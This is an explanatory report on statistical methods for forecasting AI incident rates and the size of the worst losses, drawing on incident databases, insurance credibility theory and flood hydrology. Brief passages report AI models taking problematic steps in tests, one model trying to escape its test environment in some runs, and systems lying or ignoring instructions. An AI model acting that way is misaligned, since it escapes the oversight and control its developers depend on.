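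Their main finding was that deepfake risk rose to a lasting higher level in March 2022, a year before the raw counts rose sharply. They connect this with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. That explanation works only if the rise came after the tools were released, and the estimated date of the rise changes with the analysis. In their own checks, a 6-month or 12-month half-life for the stars put the break in February 2022, and a 24-month half-life put it in September 2021. When they divided the series into five periods instead of three, the big jump came in January 2023, from 0.7 incidents a month to 6.7. These dates span 16 months, which is too wide a range to identify a particular tool as the cause.

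The paper's measure of risk is also hard to interpret. It is the difference between the observed number of incidents and the number the model predicts, and the prediction already includes a trend over time. A positive value means that a month had more incidents than predicted, which is different from more harm per use of a deepfake tool.

The weakness of stars as a measure of use is clearest at the end of the series. From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most ever, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful relative to their use. A star may come from somebody who never makes a deepfake, while one programmer could use a starred tool to build an app for a million people. If stars grew faster than use, the adjustment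 makes the recent risk look lower than it was.

Unsurprisingly, forecasts from this series disagree. Three standard models fitted to the same delay-corrected counts predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the following year.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question rather than the database. Each question has the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. A forecaster who fills in all four has to choose the exposure before looking for data on harm.

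The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics
3. a range from experts
4. no estimate at all

Forecasters should abstain when experts can't agree, or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result, so excellent crash data can't make up for poor mileage data.

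The two trends together then place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The term "mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls, as happened with the self-driving cars.

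The researchers' main example is how often chatbots give bad replies to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Incident databases were of little use for estimating this. A language model found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries about broad patterns, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The OECD's monitor produced 77 matches for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left only three individual cases.

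Mengesha and colleagues built their main estimate from company statistics. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all US chatbot users gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had also published results on how often its models replied badly to difficult conversations of this kind. From these results, they estimated that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

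| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The case therefore counts as mitigating, even though there were 1.6 million more bad conversations than the year before. The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen to be challenging, and models presumably do better on ordinary ones. The evidence for the trend is also narrow. The estimated share of bad replies didn't change between January 2024 and July 2025, so the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's figures for its newer models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company's chatbots. They rate their confidence as medium.

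They assumed that the true harm was probably between half and double their estimate, and that exposure was within a factor of 1.5. After drawing many random values from these ranges, they put a weight of 58.6% on mitigating, 31.6% on unclassifiable and 9.8% on escalating.

The 58.6% is lower than the chance that harm per conversation fell, which is about 82% under the same assumptions, because the method deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. The random draws overstate the uncertainty in one respect, because they treat errors in harm and exposure as independent. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies, so if there were fewer conversations than estimated, both figures are too high and their ratio barely changes. But the ranges don't fully capture the risk that OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to other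 chatbots.

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in three of their five worked cases: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Deliberate attacks are especially hard to assess because attackers don't disclose how often they try. In the cyberattack data, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They suspect that the fall at large firms mostly reflects changes in who contributed data. They also had no count of failed attacks, so they could not determine whether the danger per attack had gone up or down.

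### What companies tell investors

Companies often know more about their own incidents than journalists do, so their official filings might be a useful source. US-listed companies must tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026, matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies, and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident.

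Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, appeared in the filings as identifiable events. For three more, the company disclosed a related legal consequence. The filings contained general language about AI risks for 278 incidents. The few specific disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at General Motors over Cruise. Extending the search to 24 months did not change the result, so late disclosure does not explain the low count.

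Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, reached a similar result with a larger set of incidents. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, which came from three databases. For half of the incidents, the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk, before or after the incident. Filings were much more likely to cover harms that also hurt the company. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Both studies use the AIID, so they are not fully independent.

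The companies may not have broken the law. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident can be public, and even harmful, without being important to investors. But filings are a very poor basis for estimating λ. With a reporting rate of 1.3%, a forecaster would have to multiply the number of incidents in filings by about 77, and the study's confidence interval puts that multiplier between about 30 and 250. Even the corrected number would cover only incidents that were already public. A failure that a company noticed and fixed quietly would appear in neither the filings nor the AIID.

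### Tens of thousands of incidents at two companies

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources told Mills that the number could grow well beyond that. Many of the incidents had not become public, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

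A small rate can produce a very large count. According to Mills, companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs on their models, or more. If a model misbehaves in 3% of a million runs, that is 30,000 incidents. Anthropic published one such rate for its model Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. Anthropic deliberately gave the model no other way to complete the task, so the 1.5% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

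The total also mixes two kinds of exposure. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. A company that doubles its testing will find about twice as many test incidents, even if people outside the company are in no more danger. Forecasters would need two rates, incidents per test run and incidents per real task, and predicting one from the other is a separate problem.

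The reporting rate was also changing. Many of the incidents came to light because the companies had started investigating their models' behaviour, so a jump in the number found doesn't show that the models' behaviour got worse.

Mills doesn't report how many of the incidents happened outside tests. But if at least one in ten did, these two companies had more such incidents in a few months than the AIID has entries in total.

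## Estimating a rate from few events or none

A forecaster who has corrected a count for reporting and exposure still has to turn it into a rate. The difficulty depends mostly on the number of events. The AIID records hundreds of incidents a year, which is enough to fit a trend. AI accidents that kill fifty people are so rare that the count may be zero, in which case the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions.

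### Fitting a trend to yearly counts

The standard tool for counts is *Poisson regression*. Without an exposure offset, its simplest form is

log(expected incidents) = a + b × time

Because of the logarithm, the expected count in each year is e^b times the previous year's. If b is 0.37, the expected count grows by about 45% a year. Software finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Fitting an ordinary straight line would work less well, because it can predict a negative number of incidents and gives a miss of 20 the same weight in a year with 30 incidents as in a year with 300.

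The Poisson assumption also determines how much counts should vary around the trend. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so an expected count of 302 has a standard deviation of √302, or about 17. The count should then fall between roughly 273 and 331 in nine years out of ten.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. According to Atherton, the AIID's editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. The mean is 116.5 and the variance is about 454, nearly four times as large. Part of the excess comes from growth and part from the search for old Kosovo cases.

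The Loss of Control Observatory provides a starker example. This British project collects reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying and ignoring instructions, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the project logged 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. If the rate had been the same in both months and the incidents independent, the two counts would typically differ by about 22, but they differ by 148. We can't tell from two monthly totals whether the rate jumped, a few causes produced many incidents each, or more people sent in reports.

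The usual remedy is the *negative binomial* model, which lets the rate itself wander around its expected value. If μ is the expected count, then

variance = μ + α × μ²

The extra parameter α is the square of the typical percentage by which the rate varies. If that is 20%, α is 0.04, and an expected count of 302 has a variance of 302 + 0.04 × 302², or about 3,950. The standard deviation is then 63, compared with 17 under a Poisson model. The squared term grows faster than the count itself, so large counts add much less precision than they would under a Poisson model.

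### Testing the hackathon forecast

The hackathon winners' forecast of November 2025 used both models, and later counts already allow a partial test of it. The team fitted a Poisson regression to the AIID's yearly totals. They had noticed that the counts began to climb faster around 2021, so they added a *hinge*, which gives the model one growth rate before that year and another after it:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × (years since 2021, or 0 before then)

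The expected count grows by a factor of e^b a year until 2021 and e^(b + c) a year afterwards. The team gave recent years extra weight. Because 2025 wasn't over, they scaled up its partial count using the share of the full-year total that earlier years had reached by the same month. They then ran many simulations with negative binomial variation to produce 90% ranges.

The median forecasts were 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90% range for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. A second model divided the totals among seven kinds of risk. Deliberate misuse had the largest forecast for 2030, at 691 incidents.

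The team tested the method on 2022, 2023 and 2024 by fitting the model to the years before each one and then predicting that year. They compared it with a naive method that multiplies the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

| Year | Incidents in the team's data | Model's forecast | Model's error | Naive method's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
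| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's average error was much smaller, but only because of 2024. The naive method was closer in the other two years. The team argues that a model should do well when incidents surge, since that is when a forecast matters most. That's reasonable, but the evidence that this model does so comes from a single surge.

The backtests also benefited from hindsight, because the team chose 2021 for the hinge after seeing the counts for later years. A forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have known that growth was about to speed up. Even so, the model's forecasts were all too low.

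The team called its 90% ranges well calibrated because all three test years fell inside them, but it had used those same years to set the width of the ranges. A narrower setting missed 2023, so the team chose one wide enough to include it, which guaranteed that all three years would fall inside. Three years would be weak evidence even without this tuning, because ranges that cover only 70% of outcomes would still include all three about a third of the time.

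#### What happened next

Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, 20% more than the forecast of 302. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the team's data had 215 incidents for 2024 and Stanford HAI's had 233. The team may have counted fewer because it used only incidents with a risk label from MIT. If the ratio between the counts was the same in 2025, the forecast corresponds to about 327 incidents in Stanford HAI's count, 10% below the reported 362.

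The forecast was made near the end of the year, so its 10% error is less impressive than it would be for a forecast made a year ahead. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the count for the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The forecast's shortfall would also rise to about 19% if the count included the 41 events from 2025 in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026.

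The forecast of 438 for 2026 may turn out better. By the end of July, editors had added 166 events from 2026, according to Atherton's roundups. By mid-November the front page of the AI Incident Database showed entry number 1828, so editors had added about 210 more entries, covering events from any year. Of the entries added from February to July, three in five concerned events from 2026. If that share held, the count for 2026 was around 290 by mid-November and would reach roughly 345 by the end of December. Late additions could then close much of the gap to 438. Whether the forecast proves right will depend on the date of the count, which the team did not specify.

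#### The headline and the missing declines

The headline growth of 6 to 11 times by 2030 contains a simpler mistake. The team divided the 2030 range by 215, which they describe as the 2025 figure, but their table gives it as the count for 2024. Dividing by their 2025 median of 302 gives growth of about 4 to 8 times, or 33% to 53% a year rather than 43% to 62%. The recorded rise of 55% from 2024 to 2025 is then slightly above the forecast range for annual growth instead of inside it.

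The team also designed the model so that its forecasts could not fall. One step removes any dip in the yearly total, and another prevents any of the seven kinds of risk from shrinking during the forecast period. Yet two of the seven shrank from 2023 to 2024 in the team's data, with privacy and security incidents falling from 14 to 12 and socioeconomic and environmental harms from 5 to 4. Since the simulations never include a decline, a regulator can't use the 90% range for 2030 to judge how likely a decline is.

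The team acknowledges that growth will probably level off once most people who want AI are using it, and that their forecast covers recorded incidents rather than harm. Extending the trend is a sensible starting point for a year or two ahead. The 2030 figure mostly reflects the assumption that growth of about 44% a year will continue for five years. The backtests looked only one year ahead, so they provide almost no evidence that it will.

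### When nothing has happened yet

The worst incidents are too rare for regression. If ten years pass without a certain kind of very severe AI accident, dividing events by years gives a rate of zero, even though such an accident could still happen.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead. In a Poisson process the chance of no events in n years is e^(−λn). The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

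e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After ten years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.3 a year, or about one event every three years. At any higher rate, the chance of going ten years without an event would have been less than one in twenty. After four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, the limit is 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the following year would be 53%, so four years without an event rule out very little.

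The rule also works when exposure is measured in tasks. If an AI agent completes a million tasks without a serious incident, the upper limit is three incidents per million tasks. At that rate, there would be 3,000 incidents if customers then ran a billion tasks. To lower the limit to one incident per 100 million tasks, a developer would need 300 million tasks without an incident.

Seeing a few events helps less than one might hope:

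| Events in ten years | Estimated rate per year | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 (upper limit only) | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.56 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.88 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.48 to 1.84 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.1 to 12.2 | 1.5 |

With three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one event every sixteen years to nearly one a year. These intervals also assume a constant rate and independent events, so they are probably too narrow for AI.

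### The prior sets the answer

An insurer who has to set a price needs an estimate of the rate, not just an upper limit. The Bayesian approach is to start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the data came in, and then update it with the data.

For Poisson counts the most convenient prior is the *gamma distribution*. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. It behaves like a memory of having already seen a events in b years. Updating means multiplying the prior by the probability of the new data, which here are k events in n years:

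- prior: proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)
- probability of the data: proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ)
- product: proportional to λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. The new estimate is its mean:

(a + k) / (b + n)

So the forecaster simply adds the observed events to the remembered events and the observed years to the remembered years.

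Forecasters who feel they know nothing about the rate often choose a "vague" prior, and two are common. The flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats every rate as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0) is attractive because it gives consistent results whether a forecaster works with rates or return periods. For ten years without an event, the table compares these two priors with a third, more informative one, equivalent to having seen one event in 50 years.

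| Prior | Estimate after ten quiet years | Chance of an event in the next ten | Estimate if an event happens in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.10 a year | 50% | 0.18 a year |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 0.05 a year | 29% | 0.14 a year |
| One event in 50 years (a = 1, b = 50) | 0.017 a year | 14% | 0.033 a year |

The flat prior gives an estimate twice as high as the Jeffreys prior and six times as high as the third prior. All three forecasters used the same ten years of data, so the differences come entirely from the priors. An insurer who used the flat prior would charge twice as much as one who used the Jeffreys prior, and neither could cite an incident that proved the other wrong.

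The estimates from the vague priors converge quickly as events occur. After ten events in 20 years, the flat prior gives 0.55 a year and the Jeffreys prior 0.53. The third prior still gives only 0.16, because it carries as much weight as 50 years of data and only 20 years have been observed. A forecaster therefore needs a good reason to use a strong prior.

### Borrowing experience from a wider class

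One good source for a prior is the experience of similar firms. Insurers face the problem with every new customer, since a firm with no claims in two years isn't free of risk and a firm with three claims may only have been unlucky. About a century ago, actuaries who priced workers' compensation insurance developed a rule for such cases, now known as *credibility theory*. It takes a weighted average of the customer's own rate and the rate of a wider class:

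estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the customer's experience, in years or units of exposure, and K is the amount of experience at which the two rates get equal weight. Actuaries calculate K by dividing the random variance in one unit of a customer's experience by the variance of true rates across customers. K is large when customers are much alike, so the class rate gets most of the weight, and small when they differ a lot, so a customer's own record soon outweighs the class rate.

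Take an invented class of firms that use AI agents for customer service. They average 0.5 claims per million tasks, and their true rates differ with a standard deviation of 0.25. For Poisson claims, the random variance over a million tasks equals the mean, so K = 0.5 / 0.25² = 8 million tasks. One firm has had three claims in two million tasks, a rate of 1.5 per million. Its Z is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, and the estimate is

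0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 claims per million tasks

The firm looks three times as risky as average on its own record, but the insurer should treat it as only 40% riskier. With no claims, its estimate would have been 0.4 instead of zero. After 32 million tasks, Z would rise to 0.8, and the estimate would depend mostly on the firm's own record.

This is gamma-Poisson updating with a = 4 and b = 8, since (4 + 3) / (8 + 2) is also 0.7. An insurer can base its prior on measured variation among firms in the class, whereas a forecaster with a vague prior has no such data.

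For ordinary AI claims, this makes credibility theory more useful than any vague prior. It helps less with disasters that no firm in the class has suffered, because the forecaster must then look for a class among other technologies. A firm's own experience can also lose its value if the firm replaces its AI model. Its two million tasks were done with a model it no longer uses, so the insurer may have to set n back close to zero.

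### When many firms use the same model

The formulas so far assume that incidents are independent, which is wrong if one fault causes many of them. Atherton's list for February to April 2026 includes a system failure that stopped Baidu robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, and a bug that reportedly exposed camera, microphone and home-mapping data from nearly 7,000 robot vacuums. One entry in Atherton's earlier roundup, for November to January, covers at least 19 occasions when Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped school buses. If one software flaw caused all 19, they provide a lot of information about that flaw but little about how often new flaws appear.

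Clustering makes confidence intervals much wider. Suppose insurers record 40 AI incidents in a year at 40 different firms. If the incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 29 to 54. If they instead came from four faults in widely used models, each affecting ten firms, there are only four independent events to estimate from. The interval for faults runs from 1.1 to 10.2 a year, so at ten incidents per fault, the interval for incidents runs from about 11 to 102.

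The effect on the rule of three can be even larger. If 100 firms use AI agents for two years without a serious incident, an insurer might count 200 firm-years and set the upper limit at 3/200, or 0.015 incidents per firm per year. But if all 100 firms use the same model, and any serious fault would hit all of them at once, the insurer has in effect watched one system for two years. The limit is then 3/2, or 1.5 incidents per year, which is a hundred times higher.

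Most cases lie between these extremes. If N firms' yearly results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their combined record is worth about as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent firms. For 100 firms and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Adding more firms barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or ten in this case. Because most deployments rely on just three companies' models, an insurer with thousands of AI customers may have far less independent evidence than the size of its portfolio suggests.

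This also weakens credibility theory. The class rate seems reliable because it averages over many firms, but it could be far too high for a normal year if most of their claims came from one bad model update, or far too low if no such update has happened yet.

Clustering also changes the chance of an incident in a given year, even if the average rate stays the same. An average of two independent incidents a year implies an 86% chance of at least one in any year. If incidents come ten at a time, the same average means one cluster every five years, and the chance of at least one incident in any year is only 18%. An insurer could go several years without a claim, cut its prices because it concluded that it had overcharged, and then receive ten claims in a week.

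It is better to estimate separately how often faults occur and how many firms each fault hits. This is difficult because incident records rarely identify the fault or the model version behind an incident. Forecasters would need that information from developers, and even then they would have the fewest past examples of the faults that hit the most firms.

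## Estimating the size of the worst events: methods from floods and insurance

An insurer that knows how many AI incidents to expect still needs to know how large the worst one could be, and the average incident is a poor guide to that. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Plum Creek in Colorado, where a gauge recorded each year's highest flow from 1948 to 1989. In June 1965 the creek reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, about 35 times the highest flow in any other year. The average of the peaks up to 1964 would have given no reason to expect a flood that large.

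Plum Creek has what statisticians call a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than one would expect from the ordinary ones. *Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that estimates tails. Its two standard methods differ in which events they use.

### Yearly maxima

The older method keeps only the largest event of each year. A forecaster

1. divides the record into equal blocks, usually years
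2. finds the largest event in each block
3. fits a *generalized extreme value* (GEV) distribution to these maxima
4. finds the size that a yearly maximum has a 1/T chance of exceeding, which is the T-year event.

The GEV distribution is

P(yearly maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets where the maxima are centred and s sets how spread out they are. The *shape parameter* ξ (xi) sets how slowly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the size of events has an upper limit. If it is zero, the tail thins out exponentially. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and it gets heavier as ξ rises.

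The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem justifies using the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Suppose a year has n independent events, each with a chance F(x) of being no larger than x. The largest is no larger than x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^n. If this curve, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, then by the theorem that shape must be a GEV distribution. The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages, so the forecaster doesn't need to know F.

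A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1/ξ), for x of at least 1. The chance that the largest of n losses stays below n^ξ × y is then

(1 − y^(−1/ξ)/n)^n

As n grows, this approaches exp(−y^(−1/ξ)), by the same limit that produced the Poisson formula. The result is a GEV distribution with positive ξ.

The method wastes data because it uses only the largest event from each year, even if three disasters happen in that year. The record since ChatGPT came out would supply only about four maxima.

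### Peaks over a threshold

The other method keeps every event above a high threshold u and fits a *generalized Pareto* distribution to them:

P(loss > x, given that it exceeds u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far losses typically go past the threshold. This method is based on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. If the distribution of maxima approaches a GEV distribution, then the distribution of excesses over a rising threshold approaches a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025, *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*).

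This gives the severity-dependent rate λ(s) that a full forecast needs. If λ_u losses a year exceed the threshold, the rate above any higher amount x is

λ(x) = λ_u × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The T-year loss x_T, also known as the *return level*, is the amount that losses exceed once every T years on average. Setting λ(x_T) equal to 1/T and rearranging gives

[1 + ξ(x_T − u)/σ]^(1/ξ) = λ_u T

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λ_u T)^ξ − 1]

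When ξ is zero, the formula becomes x_T = u + σ ln(λ_u T).

In their basic form, both theorems assume that events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. They also describe a limit, so at any real threshold the generalized Pareto distribution is only an approximation. Padoan and Rizzelli criticise earlier work on prediction for treating it as exact.

Neither theorem specifies how high the threshold should be. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, very few events are left to fit. Forecasters usually check their choice by fitting the distribution at several thresholds. If the distribution is correct for events above u, it is also correct for events above any higher threshold, with the same ξ and with σ larger by ξ times the increase in the threshold. If the estimate of ξ keeps changing as the threshold rises, the first threshold was probably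 too low.

### How much depends on the shape parameter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI incidents cause losses above $10 million four times a year and that σ is $10 million. For the 100-year loss, λ_u T is 4 × 100 = 400. With ξ = 0.4, the loss in millions of dollars is

10 + (10/0.4) × (400^0.4 − 1) = 10 + 25 × 9.99 ≈ 260

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ξ.

| ξ | Median loss above $10 million | Mean loss above $10 million | 10-year loss | 100-year loss |
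|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17 million | $20 million | $47 million | $70 million |
| 0.4 | $18 million | $27 million | $94 million | $260 million |
| 0.8 | $19 million | $60 million | $240 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1.2 | $21 million | Infinite | $700 million | $11 billion |

The 100-year loss is about 160 times larger in the last row than in the first, but the median loss hardly changes. Someone who looked at only a few typical claims could not tell the four scenarios apart.

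The mean loss above the threshold is u + σ/(1 − ξ), which becomes infinite when ξ reaches 1. Each loss is still finite, but the average of past losses never settles down, because eventually a loss arrives that outweighs everything before it. The variance is already infinite at ξ = 0.5. You can still calculate a standard deviation from past losses, but it mostly reflects the largest loss so far.

Insurers can still cover such risks if they cap the payout. Suppose an insurer pays the part of each loss above $10 million, up to a limit. If ξ is 0.4, raising the limit from $100 million to $1 billion increases the expected payout per claim by about 9%. If ξ is 1.2, the same change more than doubles it, from $27 million to $61 million, so the price depends mainly on the limit the insurer chose.

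Short records barely constrain ξ. With n losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n. In the example, five years of data would contain about 20 losses, so an estimate of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.4 and a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.6, which includes every value of ξ in the table and more. If σ is held fixed, the 100-year loss could then be anywhere from about $70 million to more than $80 billion. Fits with a higher ξ usually have a lower σ, which narrows the range somewhat. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the insurer would need about 324 losses, or 81 years of data.

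### How US agencies estimate floods

Hydrologists face the same shortage of data and have found some practical ways around it. The guidelines by England and colleagues, usually known as Bulletin 17C, set out the method that US federal agencies are supposed to use in planning. It uses yearly maxima but fits a *log-Pearson Type III* distribution instead of a GEV. England and colleagues admit that floods don't follow any one known distribution, but the agencies have used this one since 1967, partly to keep estimates for different rivers consistent.

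In the simplest case, a hydrologist calculates the logarithm of each year's peak flow, then the mean m, standard deviation s and skewness g of those logarithms. The flood with a yearly exceedance probability of p is

log(x_p) = m + s × K

where K is a number that depends on p and g. The skewness has much the same job here as ξ in the GEV distribution, and it is just as hard to estimate from a short record, because one extreme flood can change it a lot. The guidelines therefore combine a river's own skewness with an estimate from other rivers in the region, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. This is the same idea as credibility theory in insurance.

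The guidelines also keep the exact sizes of very small floods from influencing the fit. Orestimba Creek in California had no flow in 12 years of an 82-year record. Hydrologists can use those years to estimate how often the creek fails to flood, but the exact flows don't help them estimate how large a big flood would be. A statistical test identifies the unusually low years, and the calculation uses only the fact that their flows were below some level.

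#### Floods from before the gauge

The most useful technique is to extend the record backwards. Old newspapers and high-water marks on buildings can reveal large floods that predate gauges. Sediment, scarred trees and undisturbed river terraces can reveal much older floods, or show that no flood has exceeded a certain height for centuries.

To use this evidence, the hydrologist has to decide how large a flood in each year had to be for people to know about it today. England and colleagues call this size the *perception threshold*. If there is no sign of a flood in a given year, the hydrologist enters that year's peak as somewhere between zero and the threshold, rather than recording a zero or leaving the year out.

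The Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, has a record of this kind:

- From 1165 to 1858, geological evidence shows no flood above about 150,000 cubic feet per second.
- From 1859 to 1892, people would have noted any flood above 40,000. They noted one, in 1864, of between 41,000 and 60,000.
- In 1893 and 1894 there were two more large floods, whose sizes hydrologists know only roughly.
- From 1895 to 1976, gauges provide a peak for every year. The largest, in June 1921, was between 80,000 and 103,000.
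- From 1977 to 2004, after the construction of a dam, reservoir records show no flood above 20,000.

An algorithm combines these pieces, first estimating the mean, standard deviation and skewness from the floods of known size. It then uses those estimates to work out what the years when only a range is known would contribute on average, and recalculates all three numbers. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

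| Return period | Estimated flood (cubic feet per second) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 39,800 | 29,500 to 56,800 |
| 1,000 years | 86,300 | 53,000 to 174,400 |
| 10,000 years | 177,300 | 88,700 to 545,300 |

Even with 840 years of evidence, the upper bound of the interval for the 10,000-year flood is six times the lower bound. The return period of the 1921 flood is also uncertain. It is about 270 years when estimated from a simple ranking of the floods, and 1,600 years when estimated from the fitted curve.

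England and colleagues warn against starting the historical period at the first known flood. Doing so makes the period too short and floods seem too frequent, since people may have lived by the river for decades before that flood without seeing one. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with AI. To estimate the rate of some kind of disaster, they should start the period when people would have noticed one if it had happened, rather than in the year of the first case.

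The guidelines also cover rivers that flood for more than one reason. At Pueblo, melting snow causes most floods below about 10,000 cubic feet per second, and rain causes most of the larger ones. A long record of snowmelt floods is therefore weak evidence about how large a rain flood can be. England and colleagues suggest that, where hydrologists can separate the causes, it may be more reliable to fit a curve to the floods from each cause and then combine the curves.

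All of this assumes that past floods are a fair sample of future ones. The standard procedure therefore doesn't apply to rivers that dams or development have substantially altered, and it leaves out floods from dam failures.

### From single losses to an insurer's worst year

An insurer cares about the total loss in a year as well as the largest single loss. The standard model is the *compound Poisson* sum

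S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where the number of losses N follows a Poisson distribution with rate λ and each X is the size of one loss. If the sizes are independent of one another and of N, the expected total is λ times the mean loss, and the variance is λ times the mean of the squared loss. The squares give large losses a great deal of influence.

The whole distribution of S rarely has a simple formula, so actuaries simulate it. A computer draws a number of losses for one imaginary year, draws a size for each, adds them up, and repeats this for perhaps 100,000 years. Sorting the results produces a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the chance that a year's losses exceed each amount. Actuaries plot one curve for the total and another for the largest single loss. The second needs no simulation, because the Poisson formula gives the chance of at least one loss above x in a year as 1 − e^(−λ(x)).

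These are two points on that curve for the invented AI losses:

| ξ | Chance of a loss above $100 million in a year | Chance of a loss above $1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 7.1% |

One billion dollars in property damage is also one of the thresholds in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. In the example, a loss that large occurs about once every 2,600, 60 or 13 years, depending on ξ.

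When losses have a heavy tail, a terrible year is usually a year with one terrible loss. Suppose two losses together exceed their thresholds by $1 billion. If ξ is zero, all ways of dividing the billion between them are equally likely. If ξ is 0.8, a split of $990 million and $10 million is about 250 times as likely as an even split. For very large totals, the chance that S exceeds x is therefore close to the chance that a single loss does:

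P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

This undermines the usual reason for insurance, that pooling many risks makes the total more predictable. If ten insurers, each with the invented losses above, formed a pool, losses would be ten times as frequent, so the pool's 100-year loss would equal one insurer's 1,000-year loss.

| ξ | One insurer's 100-year loss | The pool's 100-year loss | Pool's loss per insurer, compared with one insurer alone |
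|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $260 million | $675 million | 74% lower |
| 0.8 | $1.5 billion | $9.5 billion | 37% lower |
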